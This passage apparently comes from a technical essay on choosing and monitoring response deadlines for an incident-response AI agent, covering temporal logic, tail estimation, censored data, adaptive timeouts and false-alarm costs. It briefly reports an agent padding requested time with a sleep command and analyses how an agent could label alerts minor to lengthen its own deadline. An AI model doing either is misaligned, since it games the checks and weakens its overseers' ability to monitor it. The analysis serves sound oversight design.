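Recent papers attach similar guarantees to temporal logic, but few provide the guarantee someone needs when choosing a deadline. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds conformal prediction into the training of a network that learns a formula. It guarantees that the predicted set of labels for a new trace contains the true label with a chosen probability, but not that a healthy trace satisfies the formula. *Learning Temporal Logic Predicates from Data with Statistical Guarantees* (Soroka, Sinha and Lall, 2025) comes closer, with guarantees about future trajectories, but its method handles only simple formulas. *pacSTL*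 (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) starts from a formula whose numbers are already fixed and computes a range for its robustness that holds with high probability. This can help a monitor deal with uncertain predictions, but it doesn't choose the deadline d.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme-value theory promises a deadline for events rarer than any in the data. Besides the block maxima described in section 3, engineers can keep every delay above a high threshold and fit a curve to the amounts by which the delays exceed it. The result depends heavily on the shape of that curve. Say that one healthy run in 100 takes more than 12 minutes and one in 1,000 takes more than 18. Three kinds of tail fit both facts exactly:

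| Shape of the tail | Exceeded by 1 run in 10,000 | Exceeded by 1 run in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded: each further factor of ten adds half as much as the last | 21 min | 23 min |
| Exponential: each factor of ten adds 6 minutes | 24 min | 36 min |
| Power law: each factor of ten multiplies the delay by 1.5 | 27 min | 61 min |

The latest safe time in the example was 24 minutes. If the tail is bounded, a deadline of 24 minutes would almost never cause a false alarm, but with either of the other two tails it would cause more false alarms than the team might expect. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) argues more generally that committing to one family of distributions in advance can produce unsafe estimates.

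Engineers can test whether a fitted tail is reliable. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) fits tails to sessions of 1,000 timing measurements each, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, which leaves about 50 values per fit. It rejects the fitted models because the measurements depend on one another or the curve doesn't match the data it was fitted to. The paper still reports the resulting numbers, but labels them diagnostic outputs rather than timing estimates.

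Smooth curves are poorly suited to an agent's delays, which can jump. When a tool call hangs, the agent waits until the cap before retrying, which adds a fixed two minutes to the delay. If no call hung in the recorded runs, a curve fitted to them does not predict this jump. The worst-case calculation from caps includes it, so it works better for delays of this kind.

All three methods calculate a deadline from the agent's delays, which may be later than the latest safe time. The team can avoid this by fixing the deadline at 24 minutes and using the runs to estimate how often healthy incidents will exceed it. If 299 independent runs all finish within 24 minutes, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent. More data improves the estimate without changing the deadline.

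### Putting the percentile into the requirement

So far, the requirement itself has stayed absolute, and the percentage has described how often the agent will break it. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can include the percentage in the formula:

G(p → P≥0.99 (F≤24 q))

One possible requirement is that, whenever a critical alert opens, the agent must have at least a 99 per cent probability of responding within 24 minutes. This suits an agent whose language model samples its output, because there may be no finite deadline that it meets in every run. Bhardwaj and colleagues' recovery rule, which also uses a chosen probability, has a similar purpose.

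One late page doesn't violate a requirement to be on time with probability 99 per cent, because an agent that meets it is still sometimes late. A formula in PCTL, a logic for expressing such requirements, is true or false of a probabilistic model. This is usually a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) therefore learns formulas from whole Markov chains, labelled positive or negative, instead of single traces. Without a model, a monitor has to count late responses over many incidents and apply a statistical test.

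For instance, the monitor could raise an alarm if at least 4 of 100 responses are late. If the agent is on time with probability exactly 99 per cent and the incidents are independent, this happens by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. But an agent that is on time only 97 per cent of the time would still pass about 65 per cent of these tests. At four alerts a week, each test would take almost half a year. A probabilistic requirement is therefore useful for judging the agent over a long period, but somebody still has to be paged at minute 24 of each incident. The company can use both the probabilistic requirement and the per-incident deadline, with the same d.

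### Runs that stopped too early

Every calculation above takes the recorded delays as correct. The most common fault is a censored run, whose recording ended before the response came.

In a hypothetical set of 100 alerts, the agent answers 80 within 10 minutes. At minute 10, a log server restart cuts off the recordings of 10 of the remaining 20, so those runs are censored. Of the other 10, the agent answers 5 by minute 20 and 5 later. The team wants to know what share of responses take longer than 20 minutes. If it drops the censored runs, it gets 5 out of 90, or 5.6 per cent. If it treats the end of each recording as a response, it gets 5 per cent. Both figures are too low because every censored run had already lasted 10 minutes, so the team has either deleted slow runs or counted them as faster than they were.

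The usual correction is the Kaplan–Meier estimator from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. At each response time, it divides the number of responses by the number of alerts still under observation. It then multiplies the shares that remain unanswered:

share still waiting = (1 − 80/100) × (1 − 5/10) = 10 per cent.

The 10 censored runs count as pending up to minute 10 and then leave the calculation. The full method takes each response separately, but it gives the same result here because no recording stopped in between. A 20-minute deadline would be too short for twice as many runs as the team first thought.

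The estimator assumes that the recordings stopped for reasons unrelated to how much longer the agent would have taken. This may be true when a log server restarts on a schedule, but it is false when an operator kills runs that look stuck, because those are the runs that would have taken longest. Without the assumption, the data show only that between 5 and 15 per cent of responses take longer than 20 minutes. If the longest recordings all stopped before the agent responded, the estimator gives no information about response times beyond the length of those recordings.

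Not all conformal methods for censored data give the upper bound that a deadline needs. *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data* (2025) constructs lower bounds, which are times before which the event is unlikely to happen. These are useful to a doctor estimating how long a patient will survive. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) predicts the remaining time for cases still waiting at a given moment. For an alert that has been open for 10 minutes, this is more relevant than the figure for all alerts. In the example, 90 per cent of all alerts get a response by minute 20, but only half of those still open at minute 10 get one by then.

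### Other faults in the data

Failed runs can be mislabelled as normal. If the 19-minute run was a stuck agent that eventually paged by luck, the tight value for healthy runs is 13 minutes. A larger sample is more likely to include such a run. If 2 per cent of runs are unlabelled slow failures, the chance that 299 runs contain none is about 0.2 per cent, so the maximum will almost certainly come from a failed run. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of methods for learning LTL formulas, list misclassified examples among the ways real samples depart from the ideal. For a single deadline, the problem is easy to fix, because only the slowest few runs affect the result and someone can read those.

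Logs may also merge repeated attempts. An agent process might crash 8 minutes after an alert, and its replacement might page someone 5 minutes later. People waited 13 minutes, but a log that keeps only the successful attempt shows 5. For the paging rule, the team should measure from the alert to the first accepted page. To set a cap on each attempt, it needs a separate record of each, with the first censored at 8 minutes. Iannillo and colleagues' 875 fault-free runs leave out every run that reached the time limit, because the researchers retried those. The sample may therefore cover less than the 99.6 per cent of new runs that its size suggests.

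Many records can come from one incident. A network failure might open 50 alerts at once, all waiting for the same diagnosis. If 300 alerts come from six such failures and the delays within each failure are nearly the same, they amount to about six independent observations. The chance that the next failure is slower than all six is then one in seven, not the one in 301 that 300 independent alerts would give. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with robot arm recordings in which some segments shared video frames. They grouped those segments before splitting the data, so that no frame appeared in both the training and test sets. The company could likewise group its alerts by failure.

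The way the team picks runs can also bias the deadline. If it checks the dashboard at noon each day and studies whichever incidents are open, it will see too many long ones, because an 18-minute incident is nine times as likely to be open at noon as a 2-minute one. This makes the percentiles too high and the deadline too loose. McVittie and colleagues study the same bias in dementia data, where researchers who recruit people already living with the disease tend to miss those who died soon after it began. In their simulations, which combined this bias with different amounts of censoring, the usual sample-size formula gave too small a sample in almost all cases. They were estimating a range with both a lower and an upper end, whereas a deadline needs only the upper end.

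### What the agent does and what people need

Even with perfect data, a mined deadline may be a poor requirement, because traces record what the agent does rather than what people need from it. If the agent always pages someone after 19 minutes but the company starts losing orders at minute 10, the agent will meet the mined deadline on every run and the company will still lose orders. Recording 2,995 runs would make the 19-minute figure more precise, but the deadline would still be too late.

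The research literature uses "requirement" both for what a system does and for what it should do. *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (Saveri and Bortolussi, 2024) defines requirement mining as inferring a system's properties from its behaviour, to learn about the system. It then proposes using the mined formulas to monitor whether the system complies with desirable specifications. This is defensible here because somebody has already labelled the traces regular or anomalous, and the labels record a judgement about what is desirable. A tight value mined from unlabelled runs contains no such judgement. The 39.001 steps that TeLEx found describe how the two guards behaved, but nothing in the simulation determines whether an intruder should be allowed to stay that long.

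Jha and colleagues suggest uses for mined properties that are consistent with this difference. One is to extract rules from good human driving and enforce them on a self-driving car. Here too, a person has to decide which driving is good. Another is to check whether a way of driving is too cautious or too risky, which means comparing the mined value with a separate standard.

Mining recorded runs can show whether a proposed requirement is feasible. The company may need a response within 10 minutes, but in the recorded runs the agent took longer in three of ten incidents. The 10-minute deadline may still be right, but the team now knows, before publishing it, that it has to change the agent or have other software send the page.

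A mined value can also reveal expectations that nobody has written down. Hoxha and colleagues relate their method to temporal logic queries, in which an engineer leaves a gap in a formula and a program finds what makes the formula true. The answer gives people something definite to object to. An operations manager who can't say how soon the agent should page may know at once that 19 minutes is too long, and can then explain that customers start calling after 10. Runs from before the agent took over can also reveal expectations. If the human engineers had a written limit of 30 minutes but always responded within 8, other teams may have come to depend on the faster response. An agent that takes 25 minutes would then be too slow for those teams, even though it meets its requirement.

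## When should the deadline depend on the situation?

No single deadline suited all three runs in section 1. A healthy agent needed 12 minutes to deal with a slowly filling disk, but a failing agent had only 10 minutes before the company lost orders. Measurements published in 2026 suggest that real agents' runs vary at least as much.

In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed ten agent applications, from answering questions about documents to automated research, using their AgentSysBench benchmark suite. Runs lasted from seconds to several hours. Within a single trace of a coding agent, one call to the language model could take up to 30 times as long as another, mainly because the model had more text to write or more new text to read. In one trace, the slowest command, which installed a software package, took 171 times as long as the quickest, a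 small text edit. When a production agent's history grew too long, the software had the model summarise it, which took 156 seconds on average, more than half of a five-minute deadline. Production sessions also waited minutes to hours between steps, often for a person.

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded a coding agent on 111 tasks with one language model and on 33 of the same tasks with another. They report that the durations of its shell commands span three orders of magnitude. A limit long enough for the slowest command would let a quick one hang for hundreds of times its normal duration.

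Variation in completion time alone doesn't justify a more complicated rule, because a rule can use only information available when the deadline is set. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, and it took 222, 259 and 402 seconds because the agent chose a different solution each time. No feature of the task could have predicted which run would be slow, so even a deadline set for this task alone would have to allow for a 1.8-fold spread.

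### A table of deadlines

The simplest situational rule is a table with a deadline for each kind of alert. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the kinds of alert and d₁, d₂ and so on their deadlines, the requirement is

G(p₁ → F≤d₁ q) ∧ G(p₂ → F≤d₂ q) ∧ …

This is still ordinary MTL, since every bound is a constant, and an ordinary monitor can check it.

Suppose the company gives the agent 5 minutes for alerts about failing orders and 30 minutes for alerts about disk space. The 12-minute disk run then causes no false alarm, and the monitor reports the failing run at minute 5, before the company loses anything. No single deadline could achieve both results, but using two requires an alerting system that can tell the two kinds of alert apart when they open.

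The rows of the deadline table could stand for the type of task or the severity of the incident. The type of task predicts how long a healthy agent will take, while severity indicates how long the company can wait. A corrupted database may be both slow to diagnose and urgent, so a table based only on the type of task would set a long deadline even though the company needs a response soon. Whatever the rows stand for, each deadline has to stay below the latest safe time for the most urgent incident in its row.

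### A deadline computed from the state

A table works badly when urgency varies continuously. Take a car travelling at v metres per second towards an obstacle L metres away. If it can slow down by a metres per second every second, it needs v/a seconds to stop and covers v²/2a metres while stopping. The longest it can wait before braking is therefore

d(v, L) = (L − v²/2a) / v.

With L = 100 and a = 5, the deadline is 9 seconds at a speed of 10 metres per second, 3 seconds at 20, and a third of a second at 30. A constant deadline that is safe at 30 metres per second would therefore require braking within a third of a second at every speed.

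The incident-response agent can use a similar formula for disks. If a disk has V gigabytes free and fills at r gigabytes a minute, and an engineer needs e minutes to make room, the deadline is

d = V/r − e.

If 60 gigabytes are free, storage fills at 1 gigabyte a minute and an engineer needs 15 minutes, the agent has 45 minutes. At 3 gigabytes a minute, it has 5 minutes. At 5 gigabytes a minute, the formula gives minus 3 minutes, so a human can't help in time and the company needs an automatic response.

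A due time computed when the alert opens, as in section 1, can become outdated while the agent works. Suppose the disk is filling at 1 gigabyte a minute when the alert opens, so the page is due at minute 45. If the rate triples at minute 10, the remaining 50 gigabytes will last less than 17 minutes, and the page is due before minute 12. The software should therefore recompute the due time and make it earlier when the situation gets worse. Making it later when the situation seems to improve is riskier, because a brief pause in writing to the disk would set the due time too late.

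*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) computes a deadline from a predicted state in an artificial pancreas, a system that measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and controls an insulin pump. A neural network predicts the glucose level over the coming five-minute control cycles. The deadline is the time until the first prediction outside the safe range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre. If glucose is at 100 and falling by 5 every five minutes, it will reach the lower limit in 30 minutes. From 85, it will take 15 minutes. The software then looks for a sequence of states that brings the patient back to the target range within the deadline without changing glucose too abruptly.

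KnowSafe makes both a short-range and a longer-range prediction, because the longer-range one leaves more time to act but is less accurate. If only the short-range network predicts a hazard, the software allows glucose to change faster so that the correction still fits into the shorter time. In simulations, KnowSafe successfully handled 92.8 per cent of hazards, compared with 50.9 per cent for a rules-only method and 52.7 per cent for a data-only one. The computed deadline was one part of the design, so these figures don't measure how much it contributed.

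### Timeouts that follow recent delays

Sometimes a deadline should depend on how busy a service is. Chang and colleagues found that a small request to an embedding service, which turns text into numbers for searching, took 5.6 milliseconds when the service was otherwise idle and 200 milliseconds when it was also processing many long documents. A program could have learned of this difference from the delays of the last few requests, but not from the request itself.

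The best-known rule of this kind controls how long a computer waits before it sends unacknowledged data again over the internet. Paxson, Allman and colleagues (2011), in *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer*, set out the standard version. The sender keeps a smoothed delay S and a smoothed deviation V. After the first measured delay R, it sets S = R and V = R/2. For each later measurement R, it updates the deviation first and then the delay:

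V ← ¾ V + ¼ |S − R|

S ← ⅞ S + ⅛ R

timeout = S + 4V

Although the standard concerns network delays, the arithmetic works for any repeated operation. Suppose the incident-response agent's first three log queries take 8 seconds each and the fourth takes 16:

| Measured delay | S | V | Next timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 8 s | 4 s | 24 s |
| 8 s | 8 s | 3 s | 20 s |
| 8 s | 8 s | 2.25 s | 17 s |
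| 16 s | 9 s | 3.69 s | 23.75 s |

The timeout shrinks while delays are steady and grows after an unexpected delay. Most of the last increase comes from the deviation, so an erratic service gets a longer timeout than a steady one with the same average. If no reply arrives within 23.75 seconds, the sender tries again and doubles the timeout to 47.5 seconds. It normally ignores the delay of any message it has sent twice, because the reply could be to either copy. An agent that retries its tool calls has the same problem unless each attempt has its own identifier.

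A timeout that adapts to recent delays still needs some fixed numbers. The standard sets a minimum timeout of 1 second and requires any maximum to be at least 60 seconds. It also sets a starting value for connections with no measurements yet. Paxson and colleagues lowered this from 3 seconds to 1, citing a large study in which more than 97.5 per cent of connections had delays under a second. The rest would always send their first message twice. When a first message is repeated, the sender goes back to 3 seconds for the next phase. Paxson and colleagues also checked the change on eight sets of recorded traffic. In most sets, fewer than 0.1 per cent of connections would have repeated a message needlessly, but on one university's wireless network about 1.1 per cent would have.

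An accrual failure detector also learns from recent delays, but it reports a level of suspicion instead of a single expiry. After a wait of t, the level is

φ(t) = −log₁₀ P(a healthy response takes longer than t).

In section 5's example, one healthy run in 100 took more than 12 minutes and one in 1,000 took more than 18, so the level is 2 at minute 12 and 3 at minute 18. The company can attach a different action to each level, such as messaging the team's chat at 2 and paging a second engineer at 3. As the measured delays change, the levels move to different minutes without anyone editing the rule. The higher levels are only as reliable as the tail estimates described in section 5.

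These methods suit the caps on the agent's individual tool calls better than the deadline d. The limits they set rise with a slow deterioration (see section 8), so a team that uses one for d needs to cap d at the latest safe time.

### One budget for nested calls

An agent may call a second agent, which calls a tool, which queries a database. If each has its own timeout, the limits can conflict. An agent that waits 10 minutes for a helper with a 15-minute limit may give up while the helper is still working on a result that nobody will use.

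A shared budget avoids this. Let D be the time by which the whole job must finish, counted from the alert, and let t be the time already used. If the remaining essential steps need ρ minutes, the next call gets

limit = min(its own cap, D − t − ρ).

In section 3's example, D was 24 minutes and the page needed up to 4, for two attempts of 2 minutes each, which left 20 minutes for queries. A log query with a cap of 2 minutes gets the full 2 minutes if it starts at minute 9, when 11 remain, but only 1 minute if it starts at minute 19. At minute 20, the page has to go out. An agent that finishes its early steps quickly can use the saved time for later ones, which it couldn't do if the team had divided the 20 minutes equally among the calls in advance. With delays that vary 30-fold, an equal division would cut off many healthy calls and leave time unused in others.

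Every call has to pass its time limit on to the calls it makes. The caller can pass on a clock time, such as 09:20:00, or the number of seconds left. A clock time goes wrong if the two computers' clocks disagree, while a number of seconds leaves out the time the message spends in transit or in a queue. When the agent starts several calls in parallel, each can have the whole remaining time, because the job takes only as long as the slowest call. When the limit expires, the helper handling the call should stop working and the caller should stop waiting. Otherwise, the helper may restart a service after the agent has handed the incident to a human.

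### When the clock should pause

Chang and colleagues also analysed 35,037 sessions from one day of a deployed coding agent's traffic. In the median session, the model and tools ran for only 20 per cent of the time between start and finish, and in 70 per cent of sessions they ran for less than half of it. Most gaps lasted between 1 and 10 minutes, and some lasted overnight. A wall-clock limit on such a session mostly measures how quickly people answer. Chang and colleagues propose that agent software should record "waiting" as a state separate from running and finished, together with the event or deadline that should end the wait. They want this so that servers can free memory, but a monitor could use the same record to pause a deadline's clock.

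*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) provides an operator that can express such a clock. C≥τ[0,T] φ means that φ is true for a total of at least τ during the next T, with or without interruptions. One example there requires a patient's glucose to stay between 70 and 180 for at least 70 per cent of a day. For the agent, let u mean that the alert is still unanswered and h that the agent is waiting for a human. The rule

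G(p → ¬C≥10[0,120] (u ∧ ¬h))

forbids the agent to spend 10 minutes or more working on an unanswered alert during the two hours after it opens. Time spent waiting for a human doesn't count.

In an example run, an alert opens at 09:00 and the agent asks for permission to restart a service at 09:04. An engineer approves at 09:16 and the agent closes the incident at 09:19. The agent has worked for 7 minutes, within its limit of 10, but customers have waited for 19 because the fault continued while the agent waited for approval. The company therefore needs two time limits. One counts the agent's working time, pauses while the agent waits for a human, and helps to judge the agent's performance. The other runs continuously from the alert and protects the orders. If the approval never comes, only the continuous limit will expire and bring in a second engineer.

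The pause also needs a narrow definition. Some of the gaps in Chang and colleagues' data were waits for a subagent, a helper that the main agent had started. The clock should keep running during these waits because they are part of the agent's own work. It should also keep running while a slow tool finishes, if the company holds the agent responsible for choosing its tools. For a human approval, the pause should begin only when the approval system has delivered the request. Otherwise, an agent could stop its clock and avoid any deadline just by writing a question.

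### Learning the situation from data

A team may not know which features of a situation matter, or where to set the boundaries between situations. Two studies used methods that learn such distinctions from traces. Neither method learned a table of deadlines, but both show what learning one would involve.

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, started with rules that medical knowledge supports but that have gaps where the numbers should be. One of the twelve rules says that if glucose is above target and rising, and the insulin still active in the body is falling and already below β, the controller must not reduce the dose:

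G((glucose > target ∧ glucose rising ∧ insulin falling ∧ insulin < β) → ¬reduce)

To find each β, the researchers injected faults into two artificial pancreas controllers connected to simulators of 20 patients. They ran 882 faulty simulations per patient, each covering about 12 hours, and fitted the thresholds tightly to the traces that ended in dangerous glucose levels. One faulty controller produced such levels in 6.7 per cent of one patient's simulations and 92.4 per cent of another's, which suggested that patients needed different thresholds.

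The comparison monitors included one based on general medical guidelines. Two of its four rules have the same form as the paging rule, with a fixed deadline: if glucose leaves the patient's usual range, the controller must bring it back within, for example, 25 minutes. The table gives the share of dangerous situations that each monitor missed and its F1 score, which combines missed hazards and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect monitor:

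| Monitor | Missed, simulator 1 | F1, simulator 1 | Missed, simulator 2 | F1, simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General guidelines | 32% | 0.73 | 0% | 0.41 |
| Context rules without learned thresholds | 21% | 0.84 | under 1% | 0.87 |
| Context rules with learned thresholds | under 1% | 0.97 | 2% | 0.98 |

On the second simulator, the guideline monitor missed nothing because it raised an alarm nearly all the time, with a false-positive rate of 99 per cent. The context rules performed better even without fitted numbers, and fitting the numbers improved them further. Since the guideline monitor also had rules without deadlines, the results don't show how much the fixed 25-minute deadline affected its performance.

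Zhou and colleagues then tested whether one set of thresholds would work for every patient. They learned thresholds from 70 per cent of the patients and applied them to the rest. For the three patients whose results they report, these shared thresholds missed 21 to 28 per cent of dangerous situations, whereas thresholds learned from each patient's own traces missed at most 2 per cent. False-alarm rates were below 1 per cent in every case.

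The fitted numbers are insulin levels, not times. The paper also has a rule with a deadline, which requires the controller to begin a correction within a time tₛ of entering a dangerous context. Zhou and colleagues leave the choice of tₛ open, but suggest the time from fault to hazard as an upper limit. That time averaged about three hours in their simulations with one of the controllers. A safe limit would have to come from the shortest times, as in section 3.

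Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data*, worked without labels. They fit a parametric template to each trace separately, which turns the trace into a point whose coordinates are its tight values. An ordinary clustering program then groups nearby points. For a template φ with one deadline, a cluster of runs with delays above 3 and up to 8 minutes has the simple description

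φ(8) ∧ ¬φ(3),

meaning that the runs meet a deadline of 8 minutes but not one of 3.

One of their case studies used 45 minutes of traffic on a Los Angeles highway. Of 4,824 recorded vehicles, 896 changed lanes in the part of the data they studied. For each of the three middle lanes, the template had one unknown, the time a vehicle stayed there before leaving. The program found eight clusters, the largest of which contained 626 vehicles that moved to a neighbouring lane and never went back. A cluster of 12 contained drivers who wove among all three lanes. Three clusters mixed different behaviours because there was too little data to separate them. In one of these, which had 115 vehicles, one typical driver stayed in a lane for about a minute and another used a lane only to overtake. The researchers needed another program to split that cluster.

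For the incident-response agent, the method might show that healthy delays fall into two groups, around 5 and 15 minutes. The team can't use these groups alone to choose a run's deadline, because the run's delay is known only when it is over. The team still has to find something observable when the alert opens, such as the affected service, that predicts which group the run will join. It also has to check that the slow group doesn't consist of failures.

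### Can the agent set or keep its own deadline?

An agent reads the alert and plans the work, so it could also estimate how long the work should take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested whether agents can predict and control their own running time. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, removed the time limits, and asked each agent to work on each task for three different durations. The requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's container measured each run, and the agents could check a clock.

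| Agent | Within 5% of the request | More than 5% late | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 34% | 1.18× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 48% | 1.77× |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 41% | 2.86× |

A typical deviation of 2.86× means that the agent ran for either about 2.9 times the requested time or about 35% of it. Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed. When the requested time was 16 times as long, it worked only 1.9 times as long, while Astra worked 12.1 times as long. Most of this gap remained when the researchers ran each model in the other's software. On one hard question with a requested time of 75 seconds, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it looked at a clock. It started counting from there and answered after 15 minutes.

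The agents were told to work for the full time, so one that finished early broke the instruction but would have met a deadline. The late runs are therefore the relevant ones here. All three agents ran late in at least a third of cases, although Astra's overruns were mostly small. The test may overstate how often an agent would miss a real deadline, because nobody told the agents that finishing late was worse than finishing early. An agent can also fill the time without working. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, there was an explicit sleep command after the agent appeared to have finished.

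In a separate experiment, each agent predicted how long a task would take and then did it with no time limit. Sol's forecasts were too high 83 per cent of the time, Astra's 66 per cent and Fable's 63 per cent. Sol's were typically off by a factor of 3.8, Astra's by 2.9 and Fable's by 2.6. If used as deadlines, most of these forecasts would have been loose, and nearly all of the rest would have caused false alarms. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would remove their average bias but leave the scatter.

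Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken. With an elapsed-time tool, the agents' answers were almost exact. With the time stamps and other clues removed from the record, Sol's typical error was a factor of 5.4 and the other two agents' was about 2.6. It therefore makes sense to show the agent the time remaining, so that it can plan its queries, while software outside the agent keeps the official time and sends the page if the agent is late.

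### More data, wrong labels and self-reported context

Each additional deadline needs its own evidence. By the calculation in section 5, a team needs 59 independent runs to be 95 per cent confident that the longest run time will cover 95 per cent of future runs. If each of six alert types has its own deadline, the team needs 59 runs of each type. If one alert in 20 belongs to the rarest type and the agent gets four alerts a week, collecting 59 of that type takes more than five years. The chance that all six deadlines cover 95 per cent of their future runs is also lower than 95 per cent, and can be as low as 74 per cent if the six samples are independent. Zhou and colleagues could tune thresholds to each patient because a simulator gave them hundreds of faulty runs per patient. A company that relies on real incidents won't have that many.

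This objection applies to deadlines that a team estimates from the agent's delays. It applies less to a table based on harm, because the team can work out from the design of its shop how soon a payment failure leads to lost orders, without waiting for 59 failures. A reasonable compromise is to derive a separate latest safe time for each type of alert, but to estimate the agent's healthy delay separately only for types with enough runs and use one shared estimate for the rare types.

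A situational rule also fails when the software misjudges the situation. In the two-row table, an alert about failing orders that carries the disk label gets 30 minutes instead of 5. The failing agent from section 1, which paged after 14 minutes, would then go unreported. The opposite mistake gives a disk alert 5 minutes and causes a false alarm after the agent has done nothing wrong. When losing orders costs more than an unnecessary page, an uncertain alert should get the shortest deadline among the types it might belong to:

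d = min{dₖ : type k is still possible}.

The software can extend the deadline once a check has ruled out the urgent types. The drawback is that more alerts start with a short deadline, and if most of them stay uncertain for longer than 5 minutes, the table is little better than a single deadline. State formulas similarly depend on measurements. Both artificial pancreas studies assume correct glucose readings or a separate defence against false ones, and the disk formula is only as accurate as the measured filling rate.

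The agent's own reports are a weaker source because the agent can gain from them. If it assigns the severity of an alert and low severity means a longer deadline, it can meet more deadlines by calling more alerts minor. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since training that penalises late responses could favour the habit, and an honest misdiagnosis has the same effect on the deadline. A deadline based on recent delays has a similar weakness, because an agent that works slowly on easy incidents gives itself more time for the next ones. Paxson and colleagues considered an attacker who lengthens a computer's timeouts by delaying its messages. They doubted that the attacker would gain much, because anyone who can delay a message can often make it disappear too. But an agent that lengthens its own deadline gains time in which nobody checks on it.

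The company can reduce this risk by taking the context from systems that the agent can't write to, such as the alerting system, the disk's own measurements and the approval service. The agent can still use its own judgement to shorten a deadline, because a mistake would only result in an unnecessary page. If the agent considers an alert less severe than its label, it can ask the engineer on duty to change the label, and the original deadline applies until the engineer agrees.

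## What do false alarms and masked failures cost?

Whether a company uses one deadline or a table of them, it has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to notice a stuck agent sooner. A short formula expresses false alarms and late detection in the same units.

### The cost of a deadline per run

Suppose a share h of the incident-response agent's runs hang, meaning that the agent never responds, and the rest are healthy. F(d) is the share of healthy runs that take longer than d minutes. A false alarm costs a, and each minute of an unnoticed hang costs c. The average cost of a run is then

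(1 − h)·F(d)·a + h·c·d.

The first term is the cost of false alarms, which falls as the deadline d gets longer. The second is the cost of hangs, which rises with d because a hung run goes unnoticed for d minutes.

Take a = 1, so that costs are measured in unnecessary pages, and c = 0.5, so that two minutes of an unnoticed hang are as bad as one unnecessary page. Let F be 5 per cent at 15 minutes, 1 per cent at 20 and 0.2 per cent at 30. These are invented values, and a real team would have to estimate them from its runs, as in section 5. With h = 2 per cent, a 15-minute deadline costs 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 15 = 0.199 per run. The table gives the other results, along with the share of alarms that are real:

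| Deadline | Cost, h = 2% | Cost, h = 0.5% | Real alarms, h = 2% | Real alarms, h = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 0.199 | 0.087 | 29% | 9% |
| 20 min | 0.210 | 0.060 | 67% | 33% |
| 30 min | 0.302 | 0.077 | 91% | 72% |

If 2 per cent of runs hang, the cheapest of the three deadlines is 15 minutes. If only 0.5 per cent hang, it is 20 minutes, because fewer runs incur the cost of the extra waiting. The cheapest deadline changes from 15 to 20 minutes when the hang rate falls below about 1.6 per cent. Only the ratio of a to c affects which deadline is cheapest, so the team can decide how many minutes of an unnoticed hang are as bad as one false alarm without estimating either in money.

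The share of alarms that are real, or alarm precision, is

h / (h + (1 − h)·F(d)).

If an agent receives four critical alerts a week and hangs on 2 per cent of them, a 15-minute deadline produces about 14 alarms a year, of which 4 are real. A 20-minute deadline produces about 6, including the same 4 real ones.

A team that doesn't know its hang rate should probably choose 20 minutes. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the loss per run is 0.01 higher than with the best choice, whereas choosing 15 minutes when the true rate is 0.5 per cent makes it almost 0.03 higher. A year of alerts can't settle which rate is right, because 208 runs would contain about four hangs at 2 per cent and one at 0.5 per cent, and chance could easily hide that difference.

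### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every minute of a hang does the same harm. If the company loses a large order at minute T, at a cost of J, every deadline of T or later costs an extra h·J per run. If T is 18 minutes and h is 0.5 per cent, the cheapest deadline drops from 20 minutes to 15 once J exceeds the cost of about five and a half unnecessary pages. When J is very large, the formula agrees with the backward calculation in section 3, whose 24-minute limit rules out a 30-minute deadline at any hang rate.

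The formula also leaves out runs that are neither healthy nor hung. Run C in section 1 failed but still paged someone at minute 14, so a 15-minute deadline would have missed the failure. The formula counts every hang from the moment the alert opens, even though the agent might work normally for ten minutes first. This simplification doesn't change the order of the three deadlines, because it adds the same amount to the result for each.

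Both a and c can change over time (see section 8). They also depend on how people and software respond when the deadline expires, and most of the evidence on the harm deadlines cause is about those responses.

### Healthy work cut short

A short deadline can stop work that would have succeeded. In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested limits of 60, 80, 100, 120 and 150 seconds on a simulated robot that a language model steers towards a red can. The 60- and 80-second limits cut off more runs prematurely, especially when attackers had put misleading instructions into the robot's input. The 120- and 150-second limits mostly allowed more retries, which seldom turned a failure into a success but added delay and model costs.

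Zhang and colleagues chose a limit of 100 seconds. With their defences switched on, a call to the model took about 7 seconds under attack, so the robot could make about 14 decisions in 100 seconds but only 8 in 60. Runs that needed more than about 25 steps almost never succeeded. The researchers describe the effect of each limit in words, without success rates, so their results support the shape of the tradeoff but don't supply values of F(d). The methods they compared ranked the same at every limit, which supports the point in section 2 that an arbitrary limit can be good enough for comparisons.

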